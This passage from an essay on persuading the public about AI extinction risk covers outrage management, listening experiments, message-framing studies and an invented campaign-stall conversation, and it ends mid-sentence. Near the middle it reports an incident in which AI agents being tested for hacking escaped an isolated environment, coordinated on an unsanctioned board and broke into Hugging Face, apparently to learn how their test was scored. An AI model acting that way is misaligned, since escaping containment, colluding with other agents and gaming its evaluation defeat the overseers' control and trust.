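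Sandman concludes that people think they are in danger mostly because they are upset, and much less the other way round. A correlation can't establish which causes which, and he cites no study for his claim in the class. *Does Outrage Management Belong in the Public Engagement Toolkit* (Sandman, 2025) makes an exception for extreme hazards, because everyone agrees about the danger when people are dying in the streets. Superintelligence has caused no such deaths, so his theory would predict that opinions about it depend heavily on feelings.

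He derives four kinds of communication from the two components.

| Hazard | Outrage | Sandman's name for the task | What the communicator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Precaution advocacy | Gets people more upset, so that they take or demand precautions |
| Low | High | Outrage management | Calms people by dealing with whatever upset them |
| High | High | Crisis communication | Tells people they are right to be upset, and helps them bear it and choose sensible precautions |
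| Medium | Medium | Public participation | Talks through the options with people who are interested but calm |

The right row depends on the audience, the moment and the communicator's own opinion of the hazard. Sandman points out that a company may try to calm its neighbours about its emissions while activists try to alarm them about the same emissions, and both may be sincere. Similarly, if a father is frightened of superintelligence, Gary Marcus would want to calm him and Jacob Coxon would tell him he was right to worry.

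### The case for letting people vent

Venting means voicing anger, fear or grievance to someone before discussing the substance. People who run public meetings generally try to prevent it by banning interruptions and personal attacks, and sometimes by throwing people out. Sandman welcomes the outbursts. He argues that venting shows why people are upset, lets them release some of that feeling, and gives the other side a chance to respond with empathy. He thinks everyone can then discuss the hazard.

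In *Meeting Management*, Sandman compares an angry meeting to the relief valve on a tank of gas, which lets out pressure before the tank explodes. He also says that officials who pay attention can learn how angry people are, which incidents made them angry and which technical worries have got mixed up with the anger, and can pick up clues about what to fix first. This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of how emotions work.

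In Sandman's approach, officials say very little until people in the crowd start shushing each other to hear a response. The officials then repeat the main complaints back, which Sandman describes as telling the crowd "what a jerk they think you are". They agree with whatever is true and add points that the critics left out but would accept. His advice about disagreeing with the crowd has changed. In *Meeting Management* (2008), he told officials never to rebut people's errors at such a meeting and to post corrections on a website instead. In the 2024 class, he allowed some disagreement, with data, at the very end. The later advice better suits someone who warns strangers about AI, because she rarely gets a second meeting.

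### What carries over to AI

Sandman designed this method for hazards he calls "by definition small". If the hazard is larger, he says, outrage managers shouldn't try to calm anyone. A speaker who thinks AI may kill everyone can't use the method to soothe a listener who fears the same thing, because she thinks he is right, and she would be doing crisis communication instead.

Most listeners aren't frightened enough for that, and Sandman's advice for apathetic people is harder to reconcile with honesty. He says activists know their first job is to get people upset, and that "explaining why they're right to be upset can come later." He admits managing emotions works whether or not the communicator is right about the hazard. A speaker who set out to frighten people before giving them any reasons would probably not want to tell them she was doing it, so she would fail the test for manipulation.

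Listening first applies better to AI warnings when the audience is angry about something other than extinction. Sandman warned the public health students that apparent indifference to a hazard can be anger about a precaution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials kept trying to scare people about the virus who were furious about masks and lockdowns. Someone who seems indifferent to extinction may likewise be thinking about his lost income, or about the campaigner who accused him of helping the AI industry because he uses ChatGPT, and more facts about superintelligence won't help with either.

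Sandman (2008), in *Managing Justified Outrage*, separates two kinds of outrage in a real crisis. The "good" kind is mostly fear and keeps people focused on what they need to do, while the "bad" kind is mostly anger at whoever is handling the crisis and distracts them. He had always told clients to leave outrage management until a crisis was over, but he came to agree with his colleague Jody Lanard, who routinely told hers to start during it. So a speaker can apologise for the campaigner's accusation, and try to reduce the anger it caused, without making AI seem safer. If the listener is angry at the AI companies, the speaker has no reason to talk him out of it, but she shouldn't mistake his anger for agreement about extinction.

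In the same column, Sandman describes how officials told poultry farmers in Indonesian villages reached by bird flu that killing their healthy chickens would protect their own families. The farmers could see that the risk to their families was small and that the cull would ruin them. The cull mainly protected the rest of the world, and Sandman thinks the pretence provoked resistance. A campaigner who tells a laid-off illustrator that a treaty on superintelligence will bring her work back is making the same mistake.

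### Whether venting reduces anger

Pressure that needs release is a poor model of anger. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as meditation and slow breathing, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations on average. Activities that raise the heart rate had an average effect of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their effects varied, with jogging making people angrier and ball sports making them less angry. Punching or kicking things had no clear effect.

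Kjærvik and Bushman conclude that venting doesn't work. However, they report on activities such as rowing, martial arts and hitting a bag, none of which consists of telling a grievance to someone who is listening. Their review counts against the idea that anger is a pressure people can let out, but it doesn't test Sandman's meetings.

An earlier experiment is more worrying for him. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), Brad Bushman had 600 students write essays and returned them with insulting comments. Some students then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, and they ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who sat quietly. Dwelling on the insult may matter more here than hitting the bag, and people also dwell on an insult when they repeatedly tell a sympathetic stranger about it.

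Frédéric Nils and Bernard Rimé came closer to testing conversation in *Beyond the myth of venting* (2012) by showing people an upsetting film and then having them talk about it. People felt less alone when the listener was sympathetic, but they became less distressed only when the listener also encouraged them to see the film differently. The study is an imperfect guide to anger, since watching an upsetting film is different from being insulted or losing a job. It does suggest that being listened to has benefits that merely expressing a feeling lacks, but that it may not make people calmer.

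Sandman may still be right that crowds settle down when officials listen. At his meetings, time passes, people hear their complaints repeated accurately, and someone in charge admits fault. Any of these could have the calming effect he credits to venting. Kjærvik and Bushman also report that calming exercises had a much weaker effect on people whom an experimenter had just provoked (0.22 standard deviations, not statistically significant) than on everyone else (0.68). If a listener has just been insulted, a speaker might do best to try again another day.

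### Experiments on listening

Guy Itzchakov, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, has argued that good listening makes people less defensive. In four laboratory experiments published in 2017, he, Avraham Kluger and Dotan Castro had people discuss their opinions with better or worse listeners. Those with an attentive, non-judgmental listener became more aware of contradictions in their views, and their opinions became less extreme. The researchers thought a good listener makes people less anxious about how they come across, so they have less need to defend themselves.

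Later results have been weaker. *Harmony in political discourse*, by Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, studied conversations between political opponents. In one study 269 people imagined a conversation from a written description, and in another 741 watched a video of a listener and imagined talking to him. Good listening consistently made people more open to their opponents, but it didn't change their political attitudes, and the evidence that it made them keener to talk again was inconsistent. Itzchakov's explanation starts with a reduction in anxiety, but *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, a school-wide collaboration, found no such reduction after training people to listen. The participants were discussing their strengths of character, though, which few people get defensive about.

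Campaigners often cite field experiments by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. In 2016 they reported that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people in Miami for at least three months. Their larger study, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), covered 6,869 voters in three experiments. In the first, some canvassers only argued for including unauthorised immigrants, which had no detectable effect on attitudes. Others also asked voters for their views without judging them and exchanged personal stories. This shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. The other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

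Those canvassers listened and told stories in the same conversation, so the results couldn't show which had worked. Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Listen for a change*. Professional canvassers held ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, and separately whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy for at least five weeks. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and think harder about the topic, but the story persuaded them just as much without it.

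This is the best test of whether listening helps to persuade, and the result was negative. Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds* quotes one of the researchers, Roni Porat, saying that the role of listening in changing minds "may be more limited than previously thought". The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) reports that this may be because people absorbed in a good story can be persuaded whether or not they feel heard. Listening might still help in angrier conversations about AI, since the participants had agreed to a video call and presumably few of them were furious with the canvasser at the start. AI campaigners can also copy little from the experiment, because there are no stories of people who lived through human extinction. They can describe how they became worried, as the Center for AI Safety recommends, but Santoro and colleagues didn't test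 that kind of story.

Wording may matter as well. In their 2020 paper "Conversational Receptiveness", Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues studied language that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view. They used people's ratings of written arguments to train an algorithm to recognise such language. Hedges, acknowledgements of the other person's view and statements of agreement made a writer sound more receptive. Flat negations made a writer sound less receptive, as did explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore", which can come across as lecturing. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from people who disagreed with them. When the researchers taught other people to write this way, readers were more willing to work with them and rated their messages as more persuasive, though such ratings don't show that the readers changed their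 minds.

A speaker who follows the recipe could easily hedge so much that her warning is lost. She can avoid this by hedging only what she is unsure of. For example, she could say "I may be wrong about the timing", which is receptive and, for most people who fear superintelligence, true. Saying "There might possibly be some issues" is just as receptive, but it misstates what she believes.

### A procedure for one conversation

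The steps below combine Sandman's order with the findings on wording. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on warnings about AI.

1. Ask what he thinks about AI, and whether it has affected him.
2. Let him finish, even if some of what he says is false.
3. Restate his complaint in your own words and let him correct you.
4. Tell him what he is right about, including anything that people on your side did badly.
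5. Say in one sentence what you are afraid of, and ask whether you may explain.
6. If he agrees, state the concern in full, with its probability and conditions.
7. Ask what sounds wrong to him, and answer that.

The second step is hard because the speaker may be angry too. Sandman divides what angry people say into valid grievances, exaggerated ones and "garbage", and observes that everyone's instinct is to respond to the garbage first. He says this relieves only the speaker's own outrage. The speaker still has to correct a falsehood that matters at some point, or the listener may assume she accepts it. The last step is a natural place to do so.

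In the fourth step she should agree only with things she believes. A summary in Sandman's *Website Columns* advises communicators to look for points of agreement, "sometimes even irrelevant ones", before they challenge an audience. Agreeing about the weather is friendly, but pretending to share someone's opinion of immigrants so that he will listen about AI is a deception, and she would hate him to find out.

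The request in the fifth step has a precedent in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people with drinking problems. Its practitioners ask permission before giving information or advice, partly to avoid the reactance that pushing causes, but asking is honest only if the listener can say no.

An anonymous activist's guide, *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, has a useful tip for the last two steps. A speaker who notices herself repeating a point should stop and work out why it isn't getting through. But the guide also tells her to assume that a listener who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone is smart and simply unaware of some facts. That is kinder than assuming he is stupid, and it is often true, but it means she has decided he is wrong before he speaks. Marcus has read the arguments and still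 disagrees, so hearing his objection would be more informative than telling him facts.

### An invented conversation

The following conversation is invented. Ruth, who put the risk at 15% in the earlier example, is standing at a campaign stall outside a library. Marek, a translator, stops to complain that one of the campaign's volunteers told him last month that he was helping to end the world by using ChatGPT for his invoices. Ruth makes things worse by asking what he does for a living. He says he translated technical manuals for nineteen years, and now the agency sends him machine translations to clean up at a third of the rate, while she is out here worrying about robots.

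Ruth asks when the agency changed its rates and doesn't mention robots. Marek talks for several minutes about the rates, a younger colleague who has left the profession, and a minister who told translators to retrain. When he finishes, she says, "So they cut your pay, and you're spending your days fixing the thing that replaced you." Marek says it hasn't replaced him, because someone still has to know when it's wrong. She says she had that backwards. She tells him that a third of the rate for skilled work sounds rotten to her, that the volunteer was wrong about the invoices, and that she's sorry somebody from her group said that to him.

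Then she says, "I'm here because I think AI could kill everyone. Can I tell you why? You can say no." He gives her one minute. "If nobody reins in the companies building it," she says, "I think there's about a one-in-seven chance that within twenty years it kills us all or takes control from us for good. They're trying to make something better than people at nearly everything, and they don't know how to make sure it does what they want. What sounds wrong to you?"

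Marek says that last week it told the owner of a washing machine to climb into the drum. Ruth laughs and says she believes him. She says she's worried about what the companies will build later, and that she can't prove they'll get there, but the systems have been improving quickly. He asks whether her campaign would do anything about his rates. "No," she says. "It might slow some of this down, but I can't promise you it'd help with your work." He takes a leaflet, says he still thinks it's far-fetched, and goes into the library.

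Marek has heard the warning but doesn't believe it, which is a realistic result for ten minutes with an angry man. Ruth also learned that he judges AI by its mistakes in his own field, so a claim about what experts think would probably not have answered his objection. She could have overreached at several points, for example by telling him that losing his livelihood to a machine was an early case of humanity losing control. The Center for AI Safety suggests links of this kind, and this one may have some truth to it, but a man who has just explained that he is angry about his pay is likely to hear it as a change of subject.

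### Two researchers and a sceptic

A calmer conversation took place after Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, two AI safety researchers and activists, invited sceptics to talk to them. They wanted people who had used ChatGPT and heard some of the arguments but didn't see how AI could seize control from humanity. In each conversation of 30 to 60 minutes, Ladish and Tyre planned to explain their concerns briefly, leave time for questions and objections, and then talk informally about whatever seemed most relevant.

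One of the sceptics later called the format "great" in *AI Safety*. The two researchers made specific arguments and seemed mainly interested in which premises the sceptic found plausible. The sceptic agreed with most of their description of current AI but doubted the next steps, finding superintelligence hard to reason about and doubting that an AI could greatly outperform whole teams or companies. The sceptic also thought that humans are very bad at forecasting, and admitted to having done almost no thinking about the philosophy and relying instead on what experts agree about.

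The sceptic stayed sceptical but asked for things to read. The blog post then discusses an introduction by the researcher Richard Ngo, praising it as even-handed but disputing two of its claims. Of the four outcomes, the conversation achieved attention and some further effort, but belief hardly changed, roughly as we would expect from the immigration experiment. However, this was a single volunteer who arrived curious, and Ladish and Tyre gave their own reasons early instead of hearing everything first. Their openness to objections may have mattered more than who spoke first.

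### When listening replaces the warning

Listening can become another way to avoid giving the warning. A speaker who dreads saying that everyone might die can keep asking questions and feel considerate while doing it. People in Dibble's experiment hesitated before delivering a bad score, and a campaigner can hesitate in the same way for a whole evening. If Ruth had spent ten minutes discussing translation rates with Marek and then wished him luck, he would have left thinking she campaigned for translators.

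She can guard against this by deciding beforehand when she will raise the subject. In a half-hour meeting with a senator, she might decide to raise it by the tenth minute. Afterwards, she can also check whether the listener could have told a friend what she is afraid of. This is why the request for permission should state the fear. If Marek had said no, he would still have known that she thought AI could kill everyone, and he could have asked her about it another time.

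Campaigners can also appear to listen without doing so. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* soundly tells supporters to listen first and be humble, but for sceptics it recommends "bridging", which means acknowledging the sceptic's point and then moving to the campaign's core messages. In its example, the supporter says she understands doubting that the risk is real, then quotes the heads of AI companies. That answers a sceptic who didn't know these people were worried, but one who thinks they are exaggerating to impress investors would get the same reply and would be right to conclude that the supporter hadn't listened.

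## Choosing which danger to lead with

A speaker can open a warning about AI with extinction, with a real incident in which an AI system did something alarming, or with a near-term harm, meaning one that people already see or expect soon, such as job losses or damage to children. Researchers call this choice framing, which means deciding which true aspect of a danger to put first and how to word it. Several teams have tested framings of AI risk since 2023, but they measured different things, and at least one team favoured a particular framing before it began testing.

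### What people already fear

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans were worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control.

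Fear of human extinction looks less common when pollsters ask about it differently. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked which dangers carried a "high risk". According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% gave human extinction that rating, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems. People who think extinction is very unlikely can say they are concerned about it, but they won't call it a high risk.

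A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and only 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A speaker whose main fear is an uncontrolled superintelligence therefore often starts with the danger that worries her audience less. Concern also varies by party, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans describing the risks of AI as very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

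All these pollsters asked about AI directly, so their results don't show its salience, which is how high people rank an issue among all the problems they care about. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, Americans name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In the autumn of 2026, about 1% named the advance of computers and technology, while 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living. The 1% may be too low, because Gallup has no separate category for AI and someone who fears losing their job to it might answer "jobs". But exit polls from the November midterms gave a similar impression. Voters who were asked to pick one issue put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

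### Eighteen messages in competition

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for opening with everyday harms. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand that governments reduce the risks of AI, and one of their co-authors works at the campaign agency Blue State. The team already favoured jobs and relationships as themes because of an earlier Seismic survey in five countries, and they present their message test as validating that view.

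On October 20 and 21, 2025, a study showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It tested which messages would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth.

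Trippenbach and colleagues used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. In each question, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, which makes 63,780 showings (1,063 × 15 × 4), or about 3,540 per message. A typical respondent saw any given message three or four times.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks and divide by the number of times it was shown. Suppose respondents saw a message about layoffs 3,540 times and chose it as the most compelling 1,300 times and the least compelling 500 times. Its score would be (1,300 − 500) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.23. If those two counts were reversed, it would score −0.23, and if they were equal, it would score zero.

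When people rate messages one at a time, many give everything a high mark. Best-worst scaling avoids this by forcing them to choose, but it only ranks messages against each other. Respondents had to make 15,945 "most" picks and the same number of "least" picks, so the picks cancel out across all 18 messages, whatever the messages are like. The ranking therefore can't show whether the top message would move anyone to act, or whether the bottom one would move many people.

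Existential risk came last, but that doesn't mean the extinction messages failed to worry people, let alone put them off. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't ask respondents what they believed about AI before and after reading, and they didn't count any petitions or telephone calls. Respondents predicted their own behaviour while looking at four messages side by side, whereas a passer-by at a campaign stall usually hears only one.

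Three messages are also a small sample of what a person could say about extinction, and a single message can change a theme's average a lot. The mental health theme's average fell sharply because of one message, in which someone said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero. Still, the team found that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic, and it would be surprising if better wording had lifted extinction from last place to first.

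Messages about jobs scored highest in the test, but people in the focus groups rarely connected employment with politics. They cared deeply about their jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Messages about children came second but had the most consistent scores, and Trippenbach and colleagues regard children's safety as a concern that both parties share. Anyone using the test to plan a campaign might reasonably choose to lead with children's safety instead of jobs.

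### Do people avoid the thought of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction does badly as a warning partly because people avoid thinking about dying. They draw on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their view of the world. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would therefore catch people's attention but also make them defensive, leading them to dismiss it.

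The evidence for the theory is shakier than this use of it suggests. In a classic 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about either their own death or watching television. Those who wrote about death more strongly preferred a pro-American essayist to an anti-American one. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Many Labs 4* (2022), with 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories after exclusions. They couldn't reproduce the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Supporters of the theory disputed the team's early analysis. One failed replication doesn't refute hundreds of other studies, but this was a large test of a central prediction.

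Even if the effect were well established, it would be only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings about AI. Klein's participants judged essays about America and were not given a warning to accept or reject. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of terror management in responses to messages about AI.

Their own results also fit the theory badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. When focus groups talked about children, they kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. If people were simply avoiding the thought of death, they would be unlikely to have reacted so strongly to the death of a child.

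A more mundane explanation accounts for more of the evidence. People may choose the message about job losses because they find job losses more likely than extinction. The October poll covered only how high the risk was, and its results put the two dangers in the same order, with job losses at 65% and extinction at 33%. Trippenbach and colleagues offer the related explanation that people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but most adults can draw on their own experience of having a job and being a teenager.

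How a speaker should talk about extinction depends on why people resist the warning. If they can't bear the thought of dying, she should keep quiet about it, but if they find extinction implausible, she should give them a reason to think it could happen.

### A real incident

The American research firm Engagious tried to supply such a reason in the summer of 2026 by running dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

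In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of an attack on the company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

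In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 of them had joined the attack, which seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored.

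The focus groups are only weak evidence that the incident itself changed minds. Engagious had no control group, which would have required playing the old script to some groups in August and the new script to others. Instead it compared August with July, and by August there had been several more weeks of news about AI. The firm had also changed other parts of the script. It had replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored better, and it now openly admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Participants responded to the admission by naming *2001*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, and it may have helped persuade them.

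The summary leaves out who paid for the research, how many people took part and how far they turned their dials. The researchers call the script "pro-safety" and set out to find a story that would win support for regulation, so the client presumably wanted regulation. They also tested a rival script of optimistic claims, which participants found weak. The summary omits who wrote that script and whether an AI company would have recognised it as its own case, so it gives us little evidence of how the warnings would do in a real debate.

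In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included a "kill switch" for AI systems and mandatory reporting of worrying incidents. A campaigner who wants only those policies may therefore not need to convince anyone about the risk of extinction. That argument is probably still needed to win support for a government ban on superintelligence, since it is hard to see why anybody would support one because of concerns about data centres or privacy.

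A speaker who tells the story must also be careful not to overstate what it proves. It shows that AI agents can leave a test environment and break into another organisation's computers without anyone telling them to. Most accounts of how humanity could lose control include that step, and until recently sceptics could call it imaginary. But the story doesn't answer Gary Marcus, because it doesn't show that AI would try to kill people or that it could.

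### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Some critics object that every headline about the end of the world takes attention away from people AI is already hurting, for example through biased decisions or disinformation. If they are right, a speaker who leads with extinction does harm even when her audience believes her.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk distract people from present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made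 people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about present harms, whichever headlines they had read. The university summarises the results in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

This is among the better evidence on the question, because the samples were large and the researchers compared groups that had read different things. But it covers only what individuals think just after reading headlines. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction talk could still affect which problems institutions fund, which experts they consult and what regulators look at. Surveys of newspaper readers can't rule out these effects. For example, a minister with one afternoon for AI might spend it on superintelligence instead of facial recognition.

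The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) casts doubt on the distraction argument but allows that extinction talk could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. A speaker can easily avoid playing down current harms, because she can say that she is more afraid of something else without calling deepfakes trivial.

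### Stories and reading packets

Warnings about extinction are harder to make concrete, because there are no victims yet to describe. In another experiment, researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of four dangers: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story either described a single victim or gave statistics on the scale of the problem. All the stories made readers more concerned about AI, but those about a single victim did so more. Readers also rated these stories as more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically accounted for the difference in concern.

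The most effective story followed one victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It was a hypothetical case set in the future, while the other three dangers came from news reports. So a danger that hasn't happened yet can still move people when a writer shows what it does to one person. A speaker who borrows the technique has to tell her listeners that she has made the person up. A good story also raises concern equally well whether or not the danger is real. The result doesn't show that the technique works for extinction, since a single poisoning is a crime that people can easily picture.

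Longer and drier material can change some opinions too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' opinions. They found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could shift opinions at all in one sitting, they gave another group a packet they called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

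The 97 people whose answers were analysed took a more negative view of AI's effect on society after reading the packet. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if readers had changed their minds than if they hadn't, which is overwhelming evidence that opinion shifted but doesn't measure how far. Readers also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a ratio of about 37. Their views hardly changed on whether AI would replace human workers or on how responsible users and developers were for its harms.

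The result for loss of control, the closest thing in the survey to existential risk, was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that a reading list can persuade people of that danger. This may be because the sample was small or because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading. They also changed the questions about safety testing, which may partly explain the fall in confidence there. The result on AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem, because they asked the same question both times.

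Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so the study can't separate a real change of mind from a demand effect, in which people change their answers to fit what they think is expected. If you ask people what they think of AI, hand them several pages about how dangerous it is and then ask again, they can guess what you expect.

### From opinion to action

An experiment on jobs came closer to measuring what people do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement in which a fictitious politician predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement or a balanced one, and a control group read none.

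The pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64%, and made people much more likely to mention job losses when they explained why. But it had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. Two months later the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no lasting effect on their policy views. That is unsurprising, since participants had seen only one short text and, in the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen.

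In the same experiment, almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of the petitions on offer. At the end of the survey they got a link to the real petition on Change.org, and about 3% of them signed. Trippenbach and colleagues based their ranking on what people expected to do, so it may not predict what people would actually do.

The studies seem to disagree until one looks at what each of them measured.

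| Study | What people saw | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 short messages, four at a time | Which message people found most and least compelling | Jobs and children did best, existential risk worst |
| Engagious | A script citing AI leaders, then one describing the Hugging Face attack | Focus groups' reactions, with no control group | Catastrophe seemed more plausible in the second round |
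| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Concern about each kind of danger | Catastrophe headlines raised fear of catastrophe and left other concerns intact |
| Stories about victims | One story, about a person or in statistics | Concern before and after | All stories raised concern, those about one person more |
| Hou and colleagues | A packet of articles on severe risks | Several opinions before and after | Opinion of AI's effect on society fell; loss of control inconclusive |
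| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's statement about jobs | Policy views and willingness to sign petitions | More demand for policy, no more willingness to sign |

Hoes and Gilardi's findings and those of Trippenbach and colleagues can both be right. Suppose a woman's fear of losing her job is 7 on a ten-point scale and her fear of extinction is 2. She reads a headline about extinction, and her fear of extinction rises to 4. Hoes and Gilardi would record that the headline raised that fear without reducing her worry about her job. If Trippenbach and colleagues then showed her one message about jobs and one about extinction, she would pick the one about jobs, and they would record that the extinction message had lost.

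The best opening depends on what the speaker wants from her audience. If she wants people to stop and pay attention, she has some reason to start with jobs or children. If she wants them to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, she will have to talk about catastrophe at some point. A real incident looks like a promising way to introduce it, though the evidence for that is the weakest in the table. None of these researchers tested whether an opening made people rank AI higher among the country's problems, which is the result the Seismic Foundation most wants. Nor has anyone compared all three openings by following each with the same request and counting who acted on it.

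### When leading with jobs misleads

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend everyday harms both as an opening and as a route to broader regulation. They argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could produce laws on safety testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which governments could later use against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. They also admit that the strategy might fail, because politicians could respond with age limits for chatbots and consider the matter closed.

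Even if the plan is good strategy, it may not be honest. A mother might sign a petition about chatbots, then read *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and learn that the organisers hoped her signature would help prevent human extinction. If the petition asked for safety tests that would protect her son, and the organisers' website plainly stated their other fears, she would have little to complain about, because she got what she signed for. But she would have good reason to feel used if they had hidden the larger fear because it scored badly in a survey.

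Jobs are a harder case, because the remedies overlap less. A rule that makes companies test their models for dangerous abilities does nothing for a translator like Marek, so Ruth couldn't promise him that her campaign would help with his pay.

A speaker who leads with job losses can check whether they are her main concern by imagining that the government gives generous, permanent pay to everyone whom AI displaces. If she would go on campaigning exactly as before, jobs were never her main reason, and her listeners ought to know what is. A trade unionist who would stop campaigning at that point can talk only about jobs without misleading anyone.

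Engagious describes its plan as tapping into people's current concerns and then using "that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks. This could sound manipulative to an audience, but the order is innocent enough if the present harm and the future danger really are connected and the speaker explains how.

### From a chatbot to a superintelligence

Some present harms are more closely connected than others to the fear of losing control of AI. AI replaces workers mostly because it does what its makers intended, and does it cheaply. That gives a listener a reason to think AI is becoming more capable, but no reason to think anyone will lose control of it. When a chatbot tells a teenager something terrible, it may be doing what nobody at the company wanted. That is closer to what people who fear superintelligence have in mind, so it is easier to connect to their warning, even though jobs did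 better in the Seismic test.

Suppose a parents' association has invited Ruth to talk about chatbots. She might say this:

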